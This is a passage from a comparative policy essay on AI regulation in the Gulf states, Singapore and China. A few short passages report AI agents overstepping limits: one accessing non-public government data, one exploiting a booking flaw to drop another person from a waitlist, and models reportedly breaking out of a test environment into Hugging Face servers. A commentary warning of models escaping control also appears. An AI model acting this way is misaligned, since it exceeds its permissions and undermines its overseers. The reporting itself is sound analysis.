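Qatar was the first Gulf state to pass a data protection law, in 2016. In September 2024 its central bank issued an AI guideline that, despite its title, sets requirements for the financial firms it licenses. These firms need the central bank's approval before they launch a high-risk system. The central bank could therefore stop a Qatari bank from refusing loans automatically, a power that none of the national charters gives a supervisor.

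Bahrain has had a data protection law since 2018. In 2024 members of the Shura Council, the appointed upper house of parliament, proposed an AI law with fines and prison terms. The government's national policy of July 2025 instead referred companies to existing laws and adopted the shared Gulf ethics guide.

Oman also has a data protection law. Kuwait has no general data protection law, but its telecommunications regulator has privacy rules for the companies it supervises. Both countries have national AI strategies, but as of January 2025, neither had binding rules specifically on AI.

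*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) analyses the national AI strategies of all six Gulf states, together with related laws and policies. It describes a common approach of "soft regulation", built on strategies and ethical principles. It reports that, by its cutoff date, all six states had joined the non-binding UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty.

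The table places each state on the five-step scale. It counts only measures aimed at AI, not general data protection laws.

| State | Highest step for AI | Basis | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 3, rule binding the state's own bodies | Decree-law of December 2026 | Cabinet regulations still to come; step 4 only for narrow subjects and in the DIFC |
| Saudi Arabia | 2, voluntary tool or certificate | Ethics badges and self-assessment tool | A binding policy is in draft |
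| Qatar | 4, rule binding companies | Central bank's AI guideline | Financial firms only |
| Bahrain | 1, text only | National policy and Gulf ethics guide | Refers companies to existing law |
| Kuwait | 1, text only | National strategy | Evidence ends in January 2025 |
| Oman | 1, text only | National strategy | Evidence ends in January 2025 |

Qatar's high place comes from one industry, and its government has advertised its AI ethics less than the UAE or Saudi Arabia has. Six countries are too few to show whether advertising weakens enforcement. Existing supervision fits the cases better as an explanation. The strictest rules on companies appeared where a regulator already licensed them and had staff to inspect them, as in Qatar's banks and Dubai's financial centre. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have no similar supervisor for recruitment software, for example.

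### Flexibility and its critics

Supporters of the Gulf approach argue that a young industry needs room to experiment. They say officials can change a voluntary framework within months if it proves impractical, while a premature law might drive away the few companies it would govern. Albous and colleagues accept that soft regulation encourages rapid innovation, but warn of weak enforcement and possible ethics washing. They recommend stronger laws and wider participation.

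Their study rests mainly on documents, so it does not show whether companies followed the principles, or whether innovation came from light rules or from the states' heavy spending on technology. They call ethics washing a risk but do not claim to have found a government doing it. They also note that few researchers have studied how Gulf strategies are put into practice.

The order of events is some evidence for the supporters' view that the government was learning how to regulate. SDAIA published its principles in 2023, a self-assessment tool in 2024, badges in 2025, and a risk framework and a draft binding policy in 2026. But a government that was postponing regulation might have proceeded in the same order, and only the final version of the Responsible AI Policy will help distinguish the two explanations. If it keeps the registration and audit duties for large foreign companies, the learning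 explanation will be considerably more plausible.

The case for flexibility is much weaker for the state's own use of AI, because strict rules might drive start-ups abroad but not police forces, and facial recognition is no longer new. Dubai's police have run a network of facial recognition cameras called Oyoon since 2018, and credited it with more than 300 arrests in its first year. *A new charter for artificial intelligence in the United Arab Emirates*, a commentary from the Bahraini think tank Derasat, predicted that the UAE charter would reinforce the use of AI in the security and military sectors, and presented this as a benefit.

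The UAE's decree-law would do little to restrain such a network. The law covers federal bodies, and Dubai's police belong to the emirate's government. Even a federal force could argue that software that matches faces and alerts an officer is exempt because it only analyses information. Security also overrides the duty to inform people. In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA's principles discourage mass surveillance without forbidding it, and DGA Group notes that one of SDAIA's agencies operates the national data infrastructure. SDAIA would therefore have to police systems that depend on its own services.

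The EU's AI Act also exempts national security, although it covers ordinary police work. But Europeans can complain to data protection authorities and courts that are independent of the government. In the UAE, the new AI authority answers to the Cabinet, and in Saudi Arabia the crown prince, who is also prime minister, chairs the regulator's board.

Independent groups could make up for some of this by holding governments to their charters, as Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's findings on human rights suggest. But criticising the government is dangerous in the Gulf. In 2022 a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison for her Twitter activity. Courts later reduced the sentence, and she was released in 2025. A Saudi citizen who suspected that a ministry was breaking the AI principles would have to weigh that risk before saying so in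 public.

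## What followed Singapore's voluntary frameworks

In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) interpret the Davos launch of Singapore's first AI framework as a way to advertise that the country was "open for business" while claiming it would insist on some minimum standards. What the government did next is easier to examine than the Saudi badges because it published its testing method down to the individual checks. Outsiders can see how much work officials put into the method and what it doesn't cover.

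### How AI Verify works

AI Verify is a checklist and a set of free software tools that companies use to assess their own AI systems. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, and its data protection commission released a trial version in May 2022 and made the code open source in June 2023. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, now maintains it.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers eleven principles. For each, it lists desired outcomes, steps that should produce them, and the evidence a company should hold. Under transparency, for example, people affected by a system should be able to find out its purpose and limits. One step towards this is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers. The evidence is the policy document itself, so a company can honestly tick this box even if its staff never open the policy.

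There are 106 process checks. For conventional AI, such as software that scores loan applications, three of the principles also have technical tests, in which software examines the system itself.

| Principle | Process checks | Technical test |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 | No |
| Explainability | 1 | Yes |
| Reproducibility | 10 | No |
| Safety | 17 | No |
| Security | 14 | No |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes |
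| Fairness | 6 | Yes |
| Data governance | 4 | No |
| Accountability | 14 | No |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | No |
| Inclusive growth, social and environmental well-being | 6 | No |

The explainability test estimates how much each input, such as income or postcode, contributed to a result. The robustness test feeds the system unexpected inputs and checks whether it still works as intended. For the fairness test, the company names the attributes it considers sensitive and uses a decision tree to choose a measure. The software then compares the system's results with the correct ones for each group.

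A bank that tests its loan software this way might find that it approves 80 percent of the men who would repay and 72 percent of the women who would. The report will show the gap, but the bank has to decide whether eight percentage points is too much. If the bank did not name age as a sensitive attribute, the report will contain nothing about older applicants.

A company runs AI Verify on its own computers, so its data and code stay private. It then receives a summary report with the test results and a list of which documents it holds. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) says there is "no pass or fail". No rule requires the company to publish the report or show it to a regulator.

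In 2023 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that IMDA planned to gather results from industry and set pass thresholds for particular uses as the field matured. By July 2026, however, IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* suggested that universal safety thresholds may be impractical because risks vary so much between applications. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* does include guidance to help companies decide which scores are good enough.

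### Who has used it

Outsiders can't easily tell how many companies have run AI Verify, because anyone can download it and the results stay in-house. The foundation names a dozen organisations it consulted on the design, including Google, Meta, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, but gives no count of those that completed the tests.

Better figures are available for a related programme, a pilot in AI assurance that the foundation ran in early 2025. Partnership on AI's *Closing the assurance divide* (2026) defines AI assurance as assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. The pilot paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries, including banking and healthcare.

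According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, participants in the pilot rarely used ready-made test questions, except to check whether public-facing applications produced offensive or harmful content. Most wrote test cases for their own application. They usually had people or another language model grade the answers, and many warned that grading by a model needs its own controls. The foundation's summary does not report how many applications did badly or what their owners changed.

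The volunteers also brought fairly safe systems. Twelve of the 17 applications served only an organisation's own staff, and twelve (not necessarily the same ones) kept a person involved. The owner of a much more worrying system, such as a recruitment tool that rejects applicants by itself, has less reason to volunteer.

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The AI Verify Foundation introduces companies to testers, and each pair agrees its own terms and has three months to finish testing. The company must write a case study, which the foundation publishes, so the programme produces more public information than AI Verify. The sandbox covers finished applications but not the underlying models.

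In a sandbox, a regulator usually watches participants and often relaxes its rules for them. The Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* counted 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, 46 of them regulatory. Singapore's sandbox is looser. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, regulators may join as observers, but a company can keep them out, and those who do join are not expected to offer regulatory certainty. A company therefore risks little by taking part, but it can't use a good result as a defence if something later goes wrong.

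### The additions of 2026

In April 2026, Singapore added to this system by proposing an international standard for testing generative AI to ISO and IEC, the two main bodies that write technical standards. The proposal covers benchmarking, or scoring a system on a fixed set of questions, and red teaming, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Singapore presented it at a meeting it hosted for more than 35 national bodies, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* labels it "AWI TS", which marks a work item that the standards bodies have approved but not finished. Companies will not have to follow the standard even if ISO and IEC adopt it.

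In July IMDA published guidelines for a chatbot information card, which the digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared to the label on a medicine. The card answers four questions: what the chatbot can do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. IMDA "strongly" encourages at least one concrete statement under each question and gives "we take safety seriously" as an example that falls short. *AI-specific notifications mandatory for firms using personal data to train AI models* (Lee, 2026) reports that companies such as Google, Meta, DBS and Singapore Airlines will introduce their cards over the following twelve months.

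In October, Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, presented a testing guide for AI agents with recent accidents in mind. An experimental OpenAI agent had accessed non-public information in an Australian government system, and another agent, asked to book a gym class, had exploited a flaw in the booking system to remove someone from the waiting list. An agent can get the right result by unacceptable means, so under the guide, testers examine which tools it used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

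On the same day, the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Participants in the 2025 pilot had asked for such a scheme. The foundation examines each firm's technical skill, finances and track record. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation does not guarantee that the AI systems a firm has tested are safe.

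This arrangement is more demanding than the Saudi badges because the foundation judges the testers and leaves them to judge the systems. It isn't entirely independent, though, since Resaro is one of the foundation's nine premier members, alongside Google, Microsoft and IMDA itself.

The scheme also serves Singapore's image and its industry. Accredited firms must commit to doing business in Singapore. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) places the agent guide among several tools meant to establish the country's reputation as a testbed for AI safety. The Economic Development Board, which seeks foreign investors, carried an article about the accreditation plan on its website (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, EDB, 2026). However, the guide explains how to read an agent's activity logs, which suggests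 that it was not written for publicity alone.

### The rules that bind

Singapore has no general AI law and had no immediate plans for one in August 2026, according to Lim's *Assurance as Infrastructure*. Lim, a law academic at Singapore Management University, argues that existing laws already cover many harms from AI and that parliament fills gaps quickly when it wants to.

Lim's best example is the law on election deepfakes. In late 2024 parliament took about five weeks to pass a ban on election advertising that uses AI or other digital tools to show candidates saying or doing things they never said or did. A social media company that disobeys an order under the law can be fined up to S$1 million. The law is narrow, but it binds companies, and parliament passed it without waiting for a voluntary stage first.

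Personal data law reaches further, and lets the data protection commission fine a company up to S$1 million or 10 percent of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. On 20 July 2026 the commission announced that organisations must specifically tell people when they use their personal data to train generative AI. Until then a vague notice about "new product development" could suffice. Lee describes the notices as mandatory, while GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity* describes the guidelines that contain them as advisory. Both descriptions make sense, because the guidelines are not law but show how the commission will interpret the data protection act, and a company that ignores them risks being found in breach of it. Companies also must not refuse service to consumers who decline to have their data used for training.

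The central bank's AI risk guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, are harder to classify. They cover every financial institution and every kind of AI, and according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they call for institutions to set clear accountability, control risks throughout a system's life and manage AI bought from outside suppliers. None of the guidelines apply yet. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight take effect in October 2027 and the controls on individual systems in October 2028. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the bank also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

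A bank that departs from the central bank's guidelines commits no offence, but the supervisor can count the departure against it when assessing the bank's risk. This puts much more pressure on banks than a charter does, but less than the approval requirement of Qatar's central bank.

Medical software shows how binding law and experimentation can work together. The Health Sciences Authority lets selected public hospitals develop AI medical software without the usual licensing and registration, in return for safeguards such as oversight by clinicians. The hospitals have a reason to accept these safeguards, because they would otherwise have to meet the ordinary legal requirements.

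| Measure | Force | Position in December 2026 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify and the sandbox | Voluntary | Open to companies | 2 |
| Generative AI testing standard | Voluntary | Unfinished draft | 2 if adopted |
| Chatbot information card | Voluntary | First adopters due by about July 2027 | 2 |
| Agent testing guide | Voluntary | Published in October 2026 | 2 |
| Accreditation of testers | Voluntary | Five firms, for one year | 2 |
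| Financial AI risk guidelines | Supervisory expectation | Begin in October 2027 | Between 2 and 4 |
| Notice of AI training on personal data | The regulator's reading of a binding act | Since July 2026 | 4 |
| Ban on election deepfakes | Law | In force | 4 |

Singapore is therefore at step 2 for AI in general and at step 4 for a few subjects. Its public agencies follow internal guidelines, so it has no equivalent of the UAE's decree-law on federal bodies.

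Step 5 is doubtful. Lim cites penalties to show that Singapore enforces its laws, including S$1 million after hackers stole patient records from the health group SingHealth, and S$27.45 million from nine financial institutions in 2025. The first case concerned a cyberattack and the second concerned controls against money laundering, so neither penalty was for the use of an AI system.

Singapore does give orders to the foreign companies it courts. The authorities used a law on online crime to issue Meta a directive over impersonation scams in September 2025, and by early 2026 they had issued three more, to Meta, Apple and Google. This counts against the simple branding account, which predicts leniency towards such investors. But voters lose money to scams, whereas unfair hiring software is much less visible to them.

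### The case for waiting

On 17 September 2026 Teo compared AI with civil aviation, in which "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations" protect passengers. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). She added that such safeguards still need research and testing. The measures regulators announced in the following month were the agent guide, the accreditations, a cybersecurity taskforce and the financial guidelines, none of which was a bill.

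Teo had made the same comparison with aviation in February, in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Preparing to Monitor the Impacts* (Teo, 2026), where she said that AI assurance would require tests, standards and independent assessors. Singapore has now started on all three. Aviation also has an authority that can ground aircraft. If Teo means the comparison seriously, someone in Singapore will eventually need the power to stop a company from using an AI system.

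The government gives two reasons for not starting there. One is that trust is good for business. In February Teo told companies to treat safety as a "strategic competitive advantage", and predicted that those able to give strong assurance would stand out. On this view, customers will reward companies that test, so the state need not require it.

Economic theory gives this some support. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that when sellers can cheaply prove the quality of their goods, the best ones will do so. Buyers then think worse of sellers who stay silent, so the next best disclose too, and eventually nearly everyone does. This requires buyers to be able to understand and compare the proof. An AI Verify report has no pass mark, the system's owner chooses the fairness measure, and most of the checks record only that a document exists, so a customer can conclude little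 from a company's failure to produce a report. The chatbot card should work better, because every card answers the same four questions and users can easily notice when a card is missing.

Demand for testing also looks weak so far. The foundation charges nothing for accreditation, and IMDA has been working on paying part of the testers' fees in the sandbox. One tester there complained about the cost and complexity of testing. Companies that already saw assurance as a competitive advantage would not need a subsidy, although a subsidy can help start a new market.

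The other reason is that an early law would lock in immature tests, and the history of AI Verify supports this. IMDA released the toolkit six months before ChatGPT. A year later it still could not test generative AI, and the foundation did not update the main framework for it until May 2025. By then companies were moving on to agents, which needed another guide. If parliament had made the 2022 tests compulsory, companies would have spent years running them on systems they did not fit. The pilot also supports this reason, since participants found that good tests depended on the application.

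Voluntary testing misses companies that choose not to take part. IMDA's guidelines for the chatbot card list Character.AI and Replika as examples of companion chatbots, whose main risks include addiction and self-harm. Neither was among the adopters Lee listed, which were large technology companies, banks, an airline and public agencies. Others may join later, but most companies that have joined so far have a reputation to protect.

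Lim expects some of the pressure to come from government buyers, insurers and large corporate customers, which may start to demand evidence of testing. Some contracts already require it. Dubai's AI seal works in the same way. Lim accepts that the approach has limits. When someone abroad uses AI to attack Singapore, there is no local company for a regulator to question, and a flaw in the underlying model may not fall under any one regulator.

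The argument that tests are immature is a good reason to delay pass marks, but a much weaker reason to delay duties that involve no test, such as telling job applicants that software rejected them or reporting an accident to a regulator. Since 2022, AI Verify's transparency checks have covered whether a company tells people that it uses AI and for what purpose, and neither generative AI nor agents have made this check obsolete. The personal data rule that took effect in July is also a duty that involves no test, and the data protection commission introduced it after a one-month consultation.

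## What followed China's ethics principles

China published its ethics principles in June 2019 and had a binding rule on algorithms in force by March 2022. Singapore, by contrast, began with voluntary tools and has passed binding AI rules on only a few subjects. Chinese regulators can now keep a chatbot off the Chinese market or shut it down. China has also offered other states, especially developing ones, a series of non-binding plans for governing AI.

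### The rules for companies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led work on most of the domestic rules. It also runs online censorship, which helps explain what the rules emphasise.

| Rule | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; register algorithms that can influence public opinion |
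| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Label realistic fakes; verify users' identities |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; keep output in line with "core socialist values"; register some services |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden markers in the file data |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Remove banned content or face much higher fines |

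The 2022 rules cover much more than politics. They forbid platforms from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and they require delivery companies to improve the algorithms that assign orders and working hours. These duties fit the 2019 principles, which included fairness. But Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traced the rules to 2017, two years before the principles, when the Communist Party became alarmed about news apps such as ByteDance's Toutiao, where an algorithm chose what millions of people read.

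China's generative AI rules became milder between the draft and the final text. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required training data and output to be true and accurate, and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Companies and legal scholars objected that no developer could guarantee accuracy. The final version, published three months later, asked for "effective measures" to improve accuracy, left penalties to other laws and exempted systems that are not offered to the public. Saudi Arabia also softened its data law after companies complained. In China, however, the companies that benefited were mostly domestic firms trying to catch up with American ones, and the country had not needed an ethics charter to attract them.

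A new article in the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening safety supervision, but it sets no penalty. By contrast, the amendments raised the maximum fine from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for companies that fail to stop banned content.

### Registration before launch

A company must assess and register a generative AI service that has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". This covers almost any chatbot open to the public, because people can ask it about politics, but not a program that a company uses internally to rank job applicants.

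The company first tests its own model against a 2024 technical standard that became a national standard in November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion or separatism, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in specialised services. The company must keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of its model's answers must be acceptable.

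The model must also pass a refusal test. It must decline at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question that mentions the Communist Party.

The company sends its results, keywords and test questions to the CAC's provincial office, where officials test the model themselves before the file goes to Beijing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the process could take months and that many of the questions concerned political topics, including President Xi Jinping. An app that only connects to a registered model goes through a simpler procedure with the local office. Once a product is live, it must display the name and registration number of the model behind it.

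| Date | Services registered nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The latest figures come from the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and the earlier ones from MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). About a quarter of the services are in Beijing, which had 325 by late October according to 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The CAC's notice does not give the number of failed applications.

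Foreign companies have to register too. In November 2026 Apple extended the registration of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to tablets and laptops, according to a headline on the 第一财经 news site. This suggests that China is not using light rules to attract foreign technology companies, since Apple would be an obvious candidate for an exemption.

### What regulators punish

In 2023 police in Gansu province detained a man they accused of using ChatGPT to invent a fatal train crash. In 2024 a Chongqing district office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) warned the company behind an AI writing website that had produced banned content, and suspended the writing function for 15 days. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, a companion chatbot, to prison for producing obscene material for profit. One received four years and the other 18 months.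 They appealed.

The CAC also runs campaigns, including one against the misuse of AI. In that campaign's first stage, in spring 2025, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing over 960,000 pieces of content. The targets included unregistered services and apps that put one person's face on another's body. Campaigns like this protect people from fraud and sexual humiliation, but they also protect the Party from criticism, and the totals do not separate the two.

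None of the cases above concerned a biased decision about a loan or a job. A person harmed by such a decision could sue, but some claims would require more than proof of harm. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it is at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe users more care as their systems become more autonomous.

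### Ethics review

The most direct successor to the ethics texts is a system of review committees, which work much like those that approve medical experiments. In 2023 ten bodies, led by the science ministry, issued trial measures on ethics review for all of science and technology, including AI. These took effect that December. The industry ministry published a draft specifically for AI in August 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, the ministry and nine other departments adopted the final version on 20 March 2026 and published it on 3 April, and it took effect on issue. "Trial" means that the ministries expect to revise the measures, but organisations must follow them in the meantime.

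China's AI ethics review measures refer back to an article of the 2023 rules, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), that requires an organisation to set up an ethics committee only if its research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics. Other organisations may choose to set one up, but a firm whose software counts crates in a warehouse, for example, probably doesn't need one. Summaries of the measures tend to exaggerate this requirement. The commentary in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* extends it to every university, research institute and company that develops AI. A company without a committee can pay an outside service centre to review its projects.

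A committee has at least seven members, including specialists in ethics and law and people from outside the organisation. Before a project with ethical risks starts, its leader submits the project plan, the data sources, the expected users and an emergency plan. The committee normally decides within 30 days, and approval requires the votes of two thirds of the members present. Among other things, it must consider whether the developers chose their training data reasonably and guarded against discrimination. For hiring software, which the CAC does not register, this review may be the only time anyone outside the project team has to ask about bias.

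Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts:

- systems joining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and apps that can sway public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

The provincial government or the responsible ministry appoints the panel, which has at least five specialists in the field as well as experts in ethics and law. Once a project is approved, the organisation's own committee generally has to check it at least every six months.

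Experts need not, however, re-review a project already subject to registration or licensing if the regulator considers ethics as part of that procedure. The second kind of project is very close to the CAC's category of services that can influence public opinion. The ethics review for chatbots may therefore become part of registration with the content regulator, whose tests already focus mainly on socialist values and blocked keywords.

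The measures set no fines of their own and refer violations to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, personal data and scientific progress. The law on scientific progress lets authorities recover public research money and temporarily bar serious offenders from state-funded projects. These penalties are a real threat to a university laboratory but a much smaller one to a software company with private investors. The 2023 rules also leave the first investigation of a violation to the organisation where it happened.

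The wording of the 2026 measures suggests a link to the charters. Both the measures and the 2021 norms call for AI to be "controllable and trustworthy", and both refer to "human well-being" and "fairness and justice", in nearly the same words. However, the measures cite a law and two earlier documents on science ethics as their basis, not the 2021 norms.

How well the committees work is still unclear. The industry ministry ran a pilot in selected cities from 1 June to 30 November 2026. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, each participating province had to carry out at least three expert reviews, and regions that did well would receive publicity and preferential funding. If all 31 provincial-level governments had taken part and done the minimum, they would have completed 93 reviews in six months. By comparison, the CAC registered 133 services in September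 and October. These rewards give cities a reason to report success, so a list of projects that reviewers rejected or changed would be more informative than the cities' summary reports.

China continues to issue non-binding guidance alongside its binding measures. In August the government released ethical guidelines for research on AI in medical imaging, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026).

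### Principles for the rest of the world

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances infrastructure abroad. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit two weeks later. The initiative called for all countries to have an equal right to develop AI and for developing countries to have a stronger voice, and it opposed exclusive blocs.

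In July 2025, three days after the US government published a plan titled *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the organisation, with its headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the members. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

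The day after the signing, China released an action plan on international AI ethics at the World AI Conference in the same city. The plan calls for governments to manage AI risks throughout a system's life, but "in light of their national conditions", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), so each government decides what the plan requires of it. The industry ministry promised to help developing countries build their capacity to govern AI.

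China's work on technical standards may have more practical effect than these plans, because buyers can write a standard into a contract. The market regulator counts 78 international AI standards whose development China has led, 29 general and 49 for particular industries, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). It also describes a Chinese-backed proposal on the risks of generative AI as the world's first of its kind.

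These initiatives are nation branding, but for a different audience from the UAE charter's. A fund manager choosing between Dubai and Singapore is unlikely to read them, but foreign ministries will, as will governments deciding whose models and data centres to buy. In *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, Qing Yuan presents the new organisation as an answer to the appeals of the Global South, and cites World Bank figures in which a few rich countries account for 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of venture capital in AI.

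Critics see something more self-interested. A government that censors can accept the principle that every state governs AI according to its own conditions without changing anything, and can cite it in reply to foreign complaints. The organisation in Shanghai is stronger evidence of China's intentions than a declaration, because China will presumably have to pay for it every year. But it shows a wish to lead, and a government could fund the headquarters generously without changing how its own police use AI.

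### Promises and warnings in November 2026

On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, reported that the country still had no single national law on AI. IT Home reported that the agency had made much the same promise on 31 July, and DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) noted that the State Council, China's cabinet, had already announced work on such a law. The promise is therefore weak evidence that a law is close. Officials also announced safety standards for AI from development to deployment but gave no date for them.

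Later that month, Qing Yuan warned in an essay that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also said that AI might develop its own goals during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, and might threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

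The essay describes loss of control as a cross-border danger that no country can handle alone. It also criticizes governments for agreeing on phrases such as "AI for good" without turning them into compatible rules, which is true of most of China's own international texts. None of the five risk groups in China's registration standard covers a model that evades its operators. The planned safety standards could fill that gap, and regulators will show how seriously they take the warning by whether they include tests that a developer can fail.

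### Ethics or control of content

Chinese officials present their approach as a balance between development and security. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a commentary by Zhong Yan on *Qiushi*'s website described EU regulation as too strict for innovation and American policy as too careless about safety, implying that China had got the balance right.

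In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese law, argues that the rules give the public little protection and mainly signal to the industry that the state wants it to grow. This is almost the opposite of the usual Western complaint that the rules are stifling. The softened draft of 2023 fits her reading, as does the rise in registrations, which shows that the procedure has not kept many companies away.

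China appears to regulate content more strictly. Registration depends on a service's influence over public opinion, and the 20-fold increase in fines applies to banned content. According to CSET's summary of the 2025 draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, one purpose of the ethics review committees is to prevent AI from undermining "the Communist Party-led social order". A system that discusses history with the public would face far more scrutiny than an equally unfair one that sorts job applicants.

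China's AI rules also address real harms outside politics. Labels on synthetic media help protect people from scammers who impersonate their relatives. In late 2024 regulators told platforms to correct algorithms that overcharged loyal customers or pushed delivery riders too hard. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, including a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Singapore has so far issued only guidelines on the same risk. Enforcement seems strongest where the Party's interest in order coincides with the public's interest in safety, and weakest where the only people harmed are a company's own applicants or borrowers.

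| Track | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics texts of 2019 and 2021, taken alone | 1, text only | Principles without penalties |
| Ethics review | 4, rule binding companies | Committees and expert re-review; penalties only through other laws |
| Content, registration and labelling | 5, penalties actually applied | Suspensions, removals and prosecutions |
| International initiatives | 1, text only | Plans that each state applies as it sees fit; a new organisation with general aims |

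China therefore ranks higher on the scale than any other state so far, but it reached that position through its internet regulator and its laws on online content. The ethics texts contributed mainly to the committees.

### The state's own surveillance

The binding rules mostly address companies that serve the public. The generative AI measures exclude systems that the public cannot use, so a police force that builds a model for its own analysts does not have to register it. The 2023 ethics measures leave matters of national security and state secrets to other laws and regulations. A science committee of the Central Military Commission helped issue them, so military research may have some form of ethics review, but outsiders can't check.

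China's data protection law covers government bodies, but a body need not tell people that it is handling their data when telling them would impede its work. A government body that breaks the law faces an order to correct its conduct, while a company could face a heavy fine. Rules on facial recognition, in force since June 2025, require companies to offer customers another way to identify themselves. Cameras in public places are lawful when public security requires them, a condition police can nearly always meet.

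In 2019, Human Rights Watch examined a police app in Xinjiang, where China detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. It found that the system marked people for investigation over lawful behaviour such as avoiding the front door or using too much electricity. The government's AI ethics principles, published a month after the report, call for respect for human rights and privacy. Such a system should be hard to defend under those principles, but no regulator has publicly applied them to it.

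Independent groups could campaign on this in a freer country, but the Chinese authorities have closed many rights organisations and jailed lawyers who challenged the police. The 2023 measures give anyone the right to report a breach of research ethics, but the complaint goes either to the organisation accused or to the department that supervises it.

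## What followed the EU's ethics guidelines

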